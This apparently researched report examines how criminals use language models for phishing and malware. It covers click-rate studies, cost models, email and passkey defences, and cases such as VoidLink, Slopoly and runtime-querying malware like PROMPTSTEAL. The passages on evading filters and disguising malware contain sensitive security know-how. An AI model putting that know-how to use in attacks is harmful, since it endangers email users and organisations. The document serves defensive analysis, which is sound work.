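IBM's security testers also compared AI with human authors in 2023, and got a click rate of 14% for the human-written email and 11% for the AI-written one, according to SecurityWeek. The AI email took five minutes to produce, compared with the team's usual 16 hours, according to IBM's *KI gegen menschliche Täuschung*. Only one company, a healthcare business, went through with the test. Two others withdrew after seeing how convincing the emails were.

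The best sign that AI-written phishing has improved comes from Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training and has repeatedly compared AI with its own human experts. SecurityWeek reports that the AI was 31% less effective than the experts in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025, as measured by clicks. Because Hoxhunt used the same method each time, the trend is more convincing than a comparison of unrelated experiments. But Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the result, and the AI's score also depends on how good the experts' emails were each time.

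Researchers at Brigham Young University also found that AI-written messages fooled people more often, about 28% of the time compared with 21% for human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. Participants could tell whether an AI or a person had written a message only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. KSL doesn't explain whether "fooled" means that people clicked on a real link or only said they would. In the same group's survey of 180 workers, it meant only that people said they would.

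Another recent experiment measured suspicion instead of clicks. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers used AI to generate phishing emails from public Instagram posts. One group of participants rated three of these emails, another rated three real phishing emails, and both groups also saw two legitimate ones. According to Help Net Security's *Public Instagram posts provide raw material for AI phishing campaigns* (2026), the 70 participants had more trouble identifying the AI emails and sometimes found them less suspicious than the legitimate emails.

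That result may reflect the quality of ordinary phishing more than the ability of AI. Much real phishing is crude, and criminals don't need to do better if they send enough of it. A skilled human writer might have beaten the same real emails just as easily. The participants also seem to have judged emails written for other people. Someone who saw their own birthday or holiday in an email might be more trusting or more alarmed.

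All the models these researchers name date from early 2025 or before. Current models are better at research and writing, so AI-written phishing may well have caught up with skilled humans by now. Czybik and colleagues saw a hint of this when they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers and got better profiles than their local models had produced. But better profiles don't necessarily lead to more clicks, and in their own results longer profiles didn't.

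### What does a click cost?

AI changes the cost of spear phishing more clearly than it changes the click rate. Czybik and colleagues budgeted $150 to send personalised AI emails to 3,310 people, or about 4.5 cents each. They also quote a cost of 3 cents per email, based on 4,010 emails, some of which they never sent. Those emails cost about $120, made up of about $20 for web searches and an estimated $100 for renting a graphics processor. They don't itemise the other $30 in the larger budget, which may cover sending the emails.

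On the $150 budget, the AI's 330 clicks cost about 45 cents each. The human author needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of work per click. The savings from using AI depend heavily on what an attacker's time is worth. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, the human author's clicks cost about $17 each, nearly 40 times the AI's cost. At the global average wage of $2.25, they cost about $1.10 each, about two and a half times the AI's cost.

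AI can also write more phishing emails in the same time. At seven minutes per email, one person would need about 390 hours, or almost ten full working weeks, to write to all 3,310 people. The AI wrote its 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor, and a second processor would roughly halve that time.

Heiding and colleagues measured a similar gap. Researching a target and writing an email by hand took them about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for about four cents. They also estimated when phishing would be profitable. In simplified form, the expected profit from one email is:

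*profit = p × q × m − c*

Here *p* is the click rate, *q* is the chance that a click leads to money, *m* is the amount stolen and *c* is the cost of the email, including the attacker's time. Heiding and colleagues set *m* at $136 and used 2.35% as their middle estimate for *q*. At a click rate of 54%, an email brings in about $1.70 on average. This covers a few cents of computing, but not half an hour of work at US wages, about $17. The researchers conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns.

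The weakest part of this estimate is *q*, the chance that a click on a phishing link leads to a theft. Nobody had a good figure for it, so Heiding and colleagues used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. At the US university, between 21% and 44% of the people who clicked on a supervisor email entered data. Those rates are much higher, but an attacker still has to turn a password into money, which a second login step or an alert bank may prevent.

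Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the AI tool also takes 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. An attacker would have to target about 2,800 people to recover this cost with the highest value of *q*, and about 46,000 with the lowest. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the work would probably take less time now.

By the same formula, personalisation could still be worthwhile with the more modest German result. Raising the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% would bring in about 14 cents more per email with the middle value of *q*, at a cost of 3 to 4.5 cents. With the lowest value, it would bring in about 4 cents more, so the attacker would roughly break even. An attacker who expects to make much money from each click therefore has good reason to personalise, even if it doesn't triple the click rate.

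Writing phishing emails by hand can still make sense for valuable targets. The German researcher's emails had a click rate about 14 percentage points higher than the AI's, but each took seven minutes to write, worth about $4 at US wages. With the middle value of *q*, the extra clicks would pay for that time once the expected theft exceeded about $1,200. A fake invoice to a finance department can easily be worth more than that, which may be one reason people still seemed to write most business email compromise emails in 2025. If newer models now match a skilled human author, that reason no longer applies.

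## What stops AI-written phishing?

Good writing helps an attacker only against defences that judge the writing, mainly the part of a spam filter that analyses text and the person who opens the email. Other defences check where a message came from, where its link leads and which website is requesting a login, none of which depends on the wording. These defences also have gaps, but attackers don't need AI to exploit them.

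### Checking the sender

Anyone can put a bank's address in the "From" line of an email, so mail systems use three standards to catch forgeries. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server verifies with a key the bank publishes. DMARC requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the "From" line. Without DMARC, an attacker could pass both checks with their own domain while displaying the bank's.

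DMARC also lets the bank ask receivers to deliver mail that fails anyway, mark it as spam or reject it, as SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* explains. This request is only a preference under the standard itself, IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, and receivers make their own decisions. DMARC dates from 2015 but joined the internet's formal standards track only on May 20, 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

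Better writing doesn't help a forged message pass these checks. But the checks confirm only that a message came from a domain, not that the domain's owner is honest. On June 1, 2026, an attacker reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The emails passed because they came from a Slovak domain with working DKIM, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026). The attacker used a chief executive's name as the display name and asked payroll staff to send the executive's salary to a new bank account. Microsoft's account describes ordinary scripts that filled in names and addresses, and doesn't mention generative AI.

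Mail from a hijacked account passes too, because it really does come from the domain it claims.

### Reading the text

Bad spelling was a useful but indirect sign of phishing, because many phishers wrote poorly in their victims' languages, while a real bank usually had someone check its emails. Language models have removed that difference. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that it contains fewer spelling and grammar errors. Bad spelling is still a reason to suspect an email that claims to be from a bank, but its absence no longer suggests that the email is genuine.

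Chen and colleagues also tested ten phishing detectors on emails written by people and by AI. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms. A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on the AI-written emails, and the best one, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Some of this drop may be unrelated to AI, because the two sets of emails came from different collections. The test also focused on text and lacked some of the sender information that a working filter has.

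Two narrower comparisons are more convincing. When the researchers rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, the detectors' results changed significantly with the method. Results also changed when different AI models wrote emails from the same instructions. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing emails written by the AI model DeepSeek, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. But both detectors had an overall score of about 0.20 on DeepSeek's emails, so XGBoost must also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail and wasn't really better.

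Legitimate senders also use AI, which makes phishing harder to filter. Human-written phishing used persuasive techniques, such as friendliness and appeals to authority, more heavily than human-written legitimate email did. Chen and colleagues found that most of this difference disappeared in AI-written mail, because AI made legitimate emails more persuasive too, often by more than it did phishing emails.

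A language model might be a better detector, since it can assess an email's request as well as its wording. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it caught 353 (97%). It caught all 301 AI-written emails and all nine written by human experts, but only 43 of the 53 ordinary phishing emails from online databases.

This result is encouraging, but the AI-written emails all came from the researchers' own tool, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 101 of them. Claude could also see the sender's address, which it often cited as a reason for suspicion, so the result doesn't show that it could recognise phishing from the text alone.

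Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still classify all 18 correctly about one time in twenty. In an earlier, smaller test, asking models directly whether an email was suspicious improved detection, but it also made some models, including Mistral's, flag many legitimate emails.

In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms on 170 legitimate emails in English and in translation. To test the effect of better writing, they also took phishing emails that three models had already caught and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English, which left 189 usable emails.

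| Model | False alarms, English | False alarms, Bangla, Chinese and Hindi | Rewritten phishing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% | 12.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 0% |

Rewriting the emails helped some get through, but the models still caught most of them. False alarms were the bigger problem. Grok-3 caught every rewritten email but also flagged almost a quarter of the legitimate English ones, a rate few companies could work with. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better.

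### Why small false alarm rates matter

Even a very accurate filter can block a lot of legitimate mail, because most mail is legitimate. Suppose that a company receives one million messages and 1% of them are phishing. Its filter catches 99% of the phishing and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else:

| | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing (10,000) | 9,900 | 100 |
| Legitimate (990,000) | 4,950 | 985,050 |

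A third of the blocked messages are legitimate. In general, if *p* is the share of mail that is phishing, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

*share of blocked mail that is phishing = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)*

If phishing made up only 0.1% of the mail, the same filter would catch 990 phishing messages and block 4,995 legitimate ones, so five out of six blocked messages would be legitimate. Improving the catch rate barely helps, because a filter that caught all 10,000 phishing messages in the original example would still block 4,950 legitimate ones. With Claude Sonnet 4's false alarm rate of 2.4% for English, it would block 23,760 legitimate messages.

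A company can add a warning to doubtful messages instead of blocking them, but staff soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. The filter therefore needs better evidence than the text of the message.

### Signals that wording can't change

Mail filters can also look at the sender's history. Microsoft (2026) describes checks for domains that resemble a trusted one, first messages from unknown senders, and departures from a mailbox's usual pattern of contacts. A perfectly written email from the "finance director" still looks odd if it comes from an address that has never written to anyone at the company.

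The filter can also examine links. Microsoft's system opens them in an isolated environment before delivery, then checks them again when the recipient clicks. The second check matters because an attacker can link to a harmless page and replace it with a fake login form after delivery.

Signals like these exposed the 2025 campaign with the fake sales chart, but the German university's filter missed almost every email. Czybik and colleagues argue that wording alone gives a filter little evidence. They note, however, that their emails reused sender names, so a filter could have caught them once someone noticed the pattern.

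Attackers can change domains often to avoid such patterns. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this costs about one cent per email, assuming a new domain costs $1 and lasts for about 100 emails before filters react. But a new domain has no history, which is itself suspicious.

Judging the page behind a link is harder, partly because attackers alter fake pages to fool classifiers. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) tested language models on phishing websites. One model, Qwen, classified 65% of them as phishing, 5% as legitimate and 30% as uncertain. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of legitimate sites, but users must still decide how to handle sites it classifies as uncertain.

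Some attacks contain no link. According to Microsoft, about 90% of the first messages in business email compromise in the second quarter of 2026 were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" Such a short message gives a filter little to analyze, but it also leaves little for AI to improve.

### Does training help?

UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with about 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that even a 99.9% success rate could let through about 15,000 malicious emails a month. That is less than one per employee, but staff would still have to judge many emails themselves.

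The same hospital system ran one of the best experiments on whether training improves those decisions, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). Over eight months in 2023, it sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, whom it had randomly divided into five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and the material was either general or about the email they had clicked on.

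The trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The email itself mattered much more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a warning about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference with the vacation notice, which 31% of the control group and between 30% and 32% of each trained group clicked on. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

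These differences also make many companies' own figures hard to interpret. If clicks fall during a training programme with no control group, the reason may be that the later emails were less convincing.

The training had a weak effect partly because people hardly looked at it. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who received one but never finished it, but they may just have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed a plain page of advice did no better than those who didn't. But completing the exercise meant answering every question, while completing the page only meant pressing a button at the end, so finishing the exercise may have been a better sign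 of a careful person.

The hospital system's mandatory annual security course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

Czybik and colleagues nevertheless recommend training people to expect personalised phishing. At their university, the generic password email got fewer clicks than similar emails had in 2024 (5.3% and 7.0%), but the personalised AI emails got more. Staff may have learned to recognise the standard templates but not personalised messages. The researchers acknowledge that the drop in clicks on the generic email could also reflect holidays or inactive accounts, and they didn't test training with personalised examples. Training did so little against a convincing generic email at the hospital that it may well do little against personalised ones.

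Confirming unusual requests some other way is more reliable than trying to judge the email. A payroll clerk who calls the chief executive on a known number before changing the bank details will stop the fraud, however well the email is written.

### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

A one-time code often fails to stop phishing because a fake login page can pass both the code and the password to the real site. The site then issues a token, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, and the attacker takes it. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign that stole tokens this way, using emails about a supposed "code of conduct review".

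A passkey prevents this because it works only at the real site's address. Suppose a customer uses one at her bank:

1. When she sets up the passkey, her device creates two linked keys. It sends the public key to the bank, keeps the private key, and records the bank's web address alongside it.
2. When she logs in, the bank sends her browser a random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser checks the address of the page she has open and looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
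4. She approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Her device then uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the page's address.
5. The bank verifies the signature with the public key, and checks that both the challenge and the address are correct.

Now suppose an email takes her to a perfect copy of the bank's site, with one letter of the address changed. She may not notice, but the browser finds no passkey for that address, so the login stops at step 3. The attacker can request a real challenge from the bank and pass it to the fake page, but the browser still won't use the bank's passkey there. If the attacker persuades her to create a new passkey on the fake page, the bank will reject it because the bank doesn't have the matching public key. She also can't read the private key out over the phone, because she never sees it.

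This protection doesn't depend on the customer's judgement, so a more persuasive email doesn't weaken it. But if the bank still accepts passwords, an attacker can try to avoid the passkey by claiming on the fake page that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and asking for the password instead. A company gets the full benefit only if it also turns off the weaker ways of logging in, including easy account recovery through a help desk.

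Attackers can also get around passkeys with device code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for televisions and other devices without a keyboard. The device displays a short code, and the user enters it on the real login page using a phone or computer. An attacker can start this process on their own machine and send the code to a victim. The victim then logs in at the real address, where the passkey works normally, and unknowingly gives the attacker's machine access. Microsoft (2025) called this "the next generation of credential theft", but in early 2026 the company was still seeing only early signs of it.

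Passkeys also can't stop someone from running a harmful command, as in the ClickFix attacks by fake recruiters. The command can install malware, which may steal the session token after a genuine login. Passkeys also don't help when an email persuades a clerk to change an executive's bank details, because the clerk may never see a fake login page.

### After the click

When someone falls for a phishing email, a quick response can limit the damage. The company can disconnect an infected computer and end the victim's active sessions, since changing the password alone may leave a stolen token working. Czybik and colleagues also recommend giving each account only the access it needs and dividing up the network beforehand, so that an attacker with one stolen login can't reach everything.

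When an employee reports an email and the security team finds that it is malicious, the team can remove copies already in other people's mailboxes. Microsoft offers a tool that does this automatically. AI makes finding the copies a little harder, because a search for a shared phrase won't find emails that are all worded differently, but investigators can still search for a shared link or sending domain. They need to be fast, since the June payroll campaign finished sending in less than three hours.

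Companies and police can also go after the services that phishers rent. In March 2026, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a phishing-as-a-service platform that had sent about 15 million messages a month in late 2025. By June 2026 its volume had fallen by 92%, and Microsoft saw no single service replace it at a similar scale. The operation was a success, but even 15 million messages is less than 1% of the 2.4 billion phishing emails that Microsoft detected in June.

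Attackers increasingly use channels that email filters don't cover. By the end of June, malicious calls on Microsoft Teams, often from people posing as technical support, were nearly ten times as frequent as in mid-2025. A growing share of these calls went unanswered or ended quickly, which Microsoft attributes partly to its new protections.

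## How do attackers write malware with AI?

Attackers use language models to write malware much as other programmers use them to write software. Some have the model write one missing piece, others have it translate or vary code they already have, and a few have had it write nearly the whole program. The results range from a mediocre script to a program so polished that analysts took it for the work of a team. The developer's skill seems to explain much of the difference in quality.

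These attackers used AI while writing the code. Malware that queries a model as it runs is a separate development.

### Writing one piece

A person can know how an attack should work and still struggle to program it. Anthropic (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to turn that knowledge into malware.

Attackers sometimes use AI to write filler code that disguises malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found such code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that hackers linked to Russia have used against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM downloads other malware, but its code also checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. It never uses the result, and the checks only make the script look like a dull administrative tool. Some of CANFAIL's comments, the notes that programmers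 leave in code for human readers, identify blocks of code that are never used. The attackers had probably asked the model for filler, and the labels it added reveal the disguise to anyone who reads the code.

Criminals can also use AI-written code to get into a system in the first place. The attack script with the made-up severity rating, which Google reported in May 2026, skips the second login step on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. An attacker still needs a valid username and password. The script exploits a logic error: the tool's programmers had built in an exception that trusts something it shouldn't. Automated tools that look for crashes tend to miss this kind of error because it doesn't cause one, but a language model can detect that the exception contradicts the login rule. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once. Google alerted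 the tool's developer and thinks it may have prevented the attacks, so there is no record of how well the script would have worked.

### Reworking existing code

An attacker with a working program can ask a model to translate it into another programming language, perhaps so that it runs on other systems. The model can also write new versions that do the same thing with different code.

FunkSec, a ransomware program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key, may be an example of the second approach. Several researchers believe that a model wrote part of its code, according to *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. FunkSec turns off Windows' built-in antivirus program, deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps and replaces the desktop wallpaper with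 a ransom note. All of this is standard for ransomware, and Unit 42's software raised an alert for every version that ran on a customer's computer.

Unit 42 counted seven versions of a malware program built between January 1 and 6, 2025, and thinks this pace suggests AI help. This is weak evidence, because a programmer can change a few lines and rebuild a program in minutes.

### Selling ransomware without being able to write it

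Anthropic's 2025 report also describes a seller in Britain who had Claude write ransomware and then advertised it on criminal forums. The ransomware cost $400 alone or $800 with a control panel for managing victims, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The ransomware encrypted files on the victim's own drives and shared network drives, deleted the backup copies and used several known techniques to evade security software.

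Anthropic considered the ransomware capable, but its seller seemed unable to program the encryption or fix problems without Claude. This is good evidence that someone with little skill can now produce working ransomware, but Anthropic's report doesn't mention any victims. Depending on AI also made the seller vulnerable, because Anthropic could ban the account and leave them without that help, at least until they found another model.

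### Slopoly

An established ransomware gang has also tried AI-written malware, though its code was less impressive. In early 2026, IBM's security researchers found a script on an infected server while investigating an attack by Hive0163, a group known for the Interlock ransomware. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* concludes that a language model probably wrote the script.

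Slopoly is a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. It reported to the attackers' server every 30 seconds, checked for new commands every 50 seconds, ran them and sent back the results. A comment in the code described it as "polymorphic", but Slopoly cannot change its own code as it runs. The attackers probably produced copies of the script with a separate tool, which may have given each copy different names and settings. Malware authors have done this for years without AI. IBM X-Force judged the script "mediocre at best" and guessed that a less advanced model had written it.

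Slopoly was a mediocre backdoor, but it gave the gang access to the server for more than a week. It's unclear how much that mattered, because the attackers had already got in with a ClickFix lure and installed several other backdoors, and IBM couldn't recover the commands they ran through Slopoly. IBM thinks they were probably trying it out on a real victim, because they added it late in the attack.

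### VoidLink

VoidLink is the best-documented case of a skilled developer using AI to write almost an entire program. It is malware for controlling Linux servers, particularly those that companies rent from cloud providers. It can detect which cloud it is running in, hide deep inside the operating system and load more than 30 add-ons. *Illuminating VoidLink*, Elastic Security Labs' analysis of leaked source code for the parts that hide the malware, calls it sophisticated.

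Researchers at the security company Check Point at first thought that a team had spent months on VoidLink. Then they found that the developer had left a folder of project files open to anyone on the internet. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) uses those files to reconstruct how one person probably built it:

1. In late November 2025, the developer gave a small amount of existing code and a rough design to an AI agent in TRAE, a commercial coding program from ByteDance.
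2. The agent wrote a detailed plan, with schedules, coding rules and tests for three teams of programmers. The teams did not exist.
3. The agent then wrote the program in stages, each ending with code that worked. The developer's part was probably to test it, fit the parts together and refine the plan.

The earliest planning document is dated November 27. A test report dated December 4 describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. The plan had presented this as 30 weeks of work.

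File dates can be wrong, but there is other evidence. The finished code follows the plan's rules very closely, and by about December 4 someone had uploaded a working copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. Check Point's researchers also gave the plan to TRAE and got code that resembled VoidLink. This shows that an AI agent could have written the program from the plan, though not that it wrote every part.

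The speed is somewhat less remarkable than it sounds, because AI-written code can be long-winded, and the developer didn't start from nothing and seems to have known a lot about the subject. Check Point Research doesn't name any victims in its account of how VoidLink was made, so the case is evidence of what one skilled person can build in about a week, but not evidence that the malware did any damage.

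Few criminals seem to work this way. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that most people on criminal forums asked a model for malware as if typing a query into a search engine. Many were interested in running their own unrestricted models, but those who tried were often disappointed. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running such a model was "more of a burden than something productive" and that commercial models were still useful.

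### How can analysts tell that AI wrote the code?

Without leaked files like VoidLink's, analysts have to judge from the code itself whether AI wrote it. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, lists some typical signs. These include a neat comment describing every function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis, and log messages (short notes a program records about what it is doing) with similar structure and good grammar.

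Slopoly had thorough comments, thorough logging, and accurately named variables. It also contained an unused function, which may have been left over from repeated requests to the model.

False details, such as the made-up severity rating in the criminals' attack script, are better evidence that AI wrote the code than tidiness is. The flaw it exploited was still secret, so there was no published rating to copy, and a criminal has little reason to add an official-looking one to a private tool. Slopoly's "polymorphic" label is a similar clue, because a person who wrote the script would probably know it wasn't polymorphic.

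Most of these signs disappear when a programmer compiles the code, or translates it into instructions the processor can run directly. Suppose the original code has a variable called `files_found`, with a comment explaining that it counts the documents in a folder. The processor needs only a place to store the number, so the compiler drops the comment and usually the name. An analyst can use a decompiler to turn the instructions back into something like the original code, but the decompiler can't recover the comment and assigns the variable a new name. Log messages often survive because the program needs their text to record them.

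Scripts such as Slopoly normally reach the victim as readable text, so they keep their comments and names unless the attacker removes them. This makes AI-written scripts easier to recognise than AI-written compiled programs, so published cases probably overrepresent scripts.

Some features of malware can come from either a human or an AI author. Kaye points out that malware often contains example code from the internet with its placeholder names unchanged. The author may have copied the code by hand or got it from a model, and the result looks the same.

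### How well can small models write malware?

Attackers who don't want to depend on an AI company can train an open-weight model on existing malware. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato et al., 2026) tests how well this works for PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows.

The researchers collected 1,944 examples of malicious code (817 full scripts and 1,127 single-line commands), each with a plain English description of what it did. They trained four small models on most of these examples, then gave the models the descriptions of 236 others and asked for the code. Judging by how they chose the test examples, nearly half must have been single-line commands, which are much easier to write than a full program.

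To compare behaviour, the researchers ran the AI-written code and the real malware on an isolated computer and recorded which of 198 detection rules each one triggered. A rule might respond to a program that deletes backups. They left out real samples that triggered no rules, which reduced the test to 212. They also tested compressed versions of the models, which need less memory.

| Model | Valid PowerShell | Triggered exactly the same rules as the real malware | Same, compressed model |
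|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93.4% | 48.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen | 86.8% | 46.6% | 39.2% |
| Yi | 84.7% | 41.3% | 40.2% |
| Unnamed model | 78.8% | 30.8% | 32.0% |

Many of the programs that didn't match exactly came close. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index:

*J = rules that both programs triggered / rules that at least one of them triggered*

If the real malware triggers five rules and the AI-written version triggers four of those and no others, *J* is 4/5, or 80%. The median *J* for DeepSeek was 84.5%. Across the models, the typical AI-written program differed from the real one by one rule.

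These figures don't measure how many programs worked. At most about 93% of the best model's programs could have worked, because the rest weren't valid PowerShell and wouldn't run. A program can trigger a rule by trying to do something and failing, so even an exact match might not work. A program might also work without matching if it does the same job in a different way.

The conditions also favoured the models. Pianese and colleagues turned off the computer's security software because they were studying what the code did, not whether it could avoid detection. The descriptions explained the attack step by step and named the parts of Windows involved. Someone who can write such a description already understands the attack, so the test mostly measured whether a model can turn a good specification into code. But the models were small even for 2024, when their developers released them, and current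 open-weight models would probably do much better.

The study also suggests that tidy code is weak evidence of AI authorship. A standard checking tool found no style problems in 42% to 44% of the programs written by the uncompressed models and in 39% of the real malware. A difference this small would be little help in judging a single file, though training on real malware may have made the models' code less tidy than usual.

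### How much malware is AI-made?

Nobody has a sound estimate of how much malware is written with AI. The question is also ambiguous, because counting files would give a different answer from counting attacks. In a count of files, a million slightly different versions of one human-written program could far outweigh an AI-written backdoor used in a single important break-in.

One widely quotable claim is that the AI-made share of malware rose from 2% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. It appears in a survey of research by Ahi and Valizadeh (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy*, which gives these figures:

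| Year | All malware detections | AI-assisted share | AI-assisted detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 83.3 million | 2% | 1.7 million |
| 2022 | 104.5 million | 5% | 5.2 million |
| 2023 | 150.0 million | 15% | 22.5 million |
| 2024 | 184.3 million | 30% | 55.3 million |
| 2025 | 221.2 million | 50% | 110.6 million |

The survey describes the 2025 figure as a projection, but people can easily omit that word when they repeat the claim. Ahi and Valizadeh cite Cybersecurity Ventures' *2024 Cybersecurity Almanac* (Morgan, 2024) as their source, but the almanac gives no AI share of malware for any year. It does include IBM's statement that its researchers had not yet seen any AI-engineered campaigns.

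The almanac is dated June 24, 2024, but the survey cites an edition from January 2, 2024, which might have contained different figures. Even so, an edition published that early couldn't have included measurements of malware in 2024 or 2025.

The early figures are also hard to reconcile with when language models became available. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, the best-known models for writing code, were available only in limited previews. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so nearly all of the supposed 5.2 million AI-assisted detections that year would have come before it. Some attackers may have had early access to coding models, but there is no good evidence that they used them on anything like this scale, so the claim is too weak to rely on.

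Unit 42 researchers collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks. They found only 12 (3%) there. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

The researchers started with AI-linked samples and didn't count other malware, so the 3% is not the share of all malware that is AI-made. Nor does it reliably measure how often AI-written malware reaches victims. Some of the 12 were linked to AI only by how attackers delivered or advertised them, and eight of the listed files were FunkSec, though the text counts seven FunkSec versions. The search of customers' computers covered only December 2024 to June 2025, so it could not have found VoidLink or Slopoly. If an attacker had hidden the AI's part well, the sample would probably not have been in the collection.

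Unit 42's leaders sound more worried than this study would suggest. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, Sam Rubin, a senior vice president, calls AI a "generational shift in cybersecurity". He based this on the company's tests of newer models and on recent attacks, so he may be right about 2026 even if AI-written malware was still rare among the company's customers in early 2025.

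The broadest evidence on real break-ins in 2025 comes from Mandiant, which spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents that year. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from human mistakes and weaknesses in how organisations run their systems.

That judgement is about what caused the breaches and doesn't cover how often attackers used AI-written code once they were inside. The Slopoly attackers used AI-written code, but it didn't cause the breach. The attack began when someone fell for a ClickFix lure, and the gang already controlled the server when it installed the AI-written backdoor.

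## What changes when malware calls a model as it runs?

VoidLink and Slopoly ran without a model once they were complete. Other malware leaves part of its code unwritten. While it runs, it sends a stored plain-language request to a language model and acts on the reply. Most known examples are experiments, and the model added little to the best-documented one that attackers used on victims. Attackers have achieved much more by calling the model from their own systems, where agent frameworks now carry out whole stages of a break-in.

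### A request in place of code

Malware that steals documents normally contains the commands for finding and copying them, but malware that calls a model may contain only a description of the documents. It sends this description to the model's API with an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. The model sends back commands, and the malware runs them.

The attacker benefits mainly because a scanner has less fixed code to recognise. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the US research organisation MITRE, explained this in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) with the example of a Russian espionage tool. A scan of the file would find no code for stealing data, because the model had not yet written it. The model may also word its reply differently each time, so commands from one infected computer may not match those from the next.

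The other possible gain is that the malware can adapt to the computer it infects. If it sends the model information about what is on the computer, the model can choose a suitable next step. For example, the model could pick out a folder of contracts even if the folder has a Portuguese name that the attacker didn't expect.

The design also creates problems for the attacker. The malware can't get its commands on a computer that has no connection to the model. An analyst who finds the access key in the file can report it, and the provider can cut off every copy of the malware that uses that key. The provider can also see the requests, which may describe the attack in plain language. The request stored in the malware is a fixed pattern, so a scanner can search for it.

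### What five programs asked for

Google Threat Intelligence Group described three of these programs in November 2025, and added HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY in 2026.

| Program | What it asked the model for | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Windows commands to collect system details and copy documents | Yes, in Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | A new version of its own code | No, experimental |
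| PromptLock | Scripts to search, steal and encrypt files | No, academic prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and run more malware | Probably not, apparently a test |
| PROMPTSPY | Where to tap or swipe on a phone | Google names no victims |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a model in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator. While the victim answered questions about the picture they wanted, the malware queried Qwen, an open-weight model hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face, to get Windows commands. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the collected data to the attackers.

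The model contributed little. The requests Google published are fixed text and contain no information about the victim's computer, so the model could not adapt its commands to it. A programmer could have written similar commands in a few lines. Russo called the operation "fairly primitive" and regarded it as a pilot, since people had scripted all the decisions. APT28 kept working on it, and later samples hid their code better.

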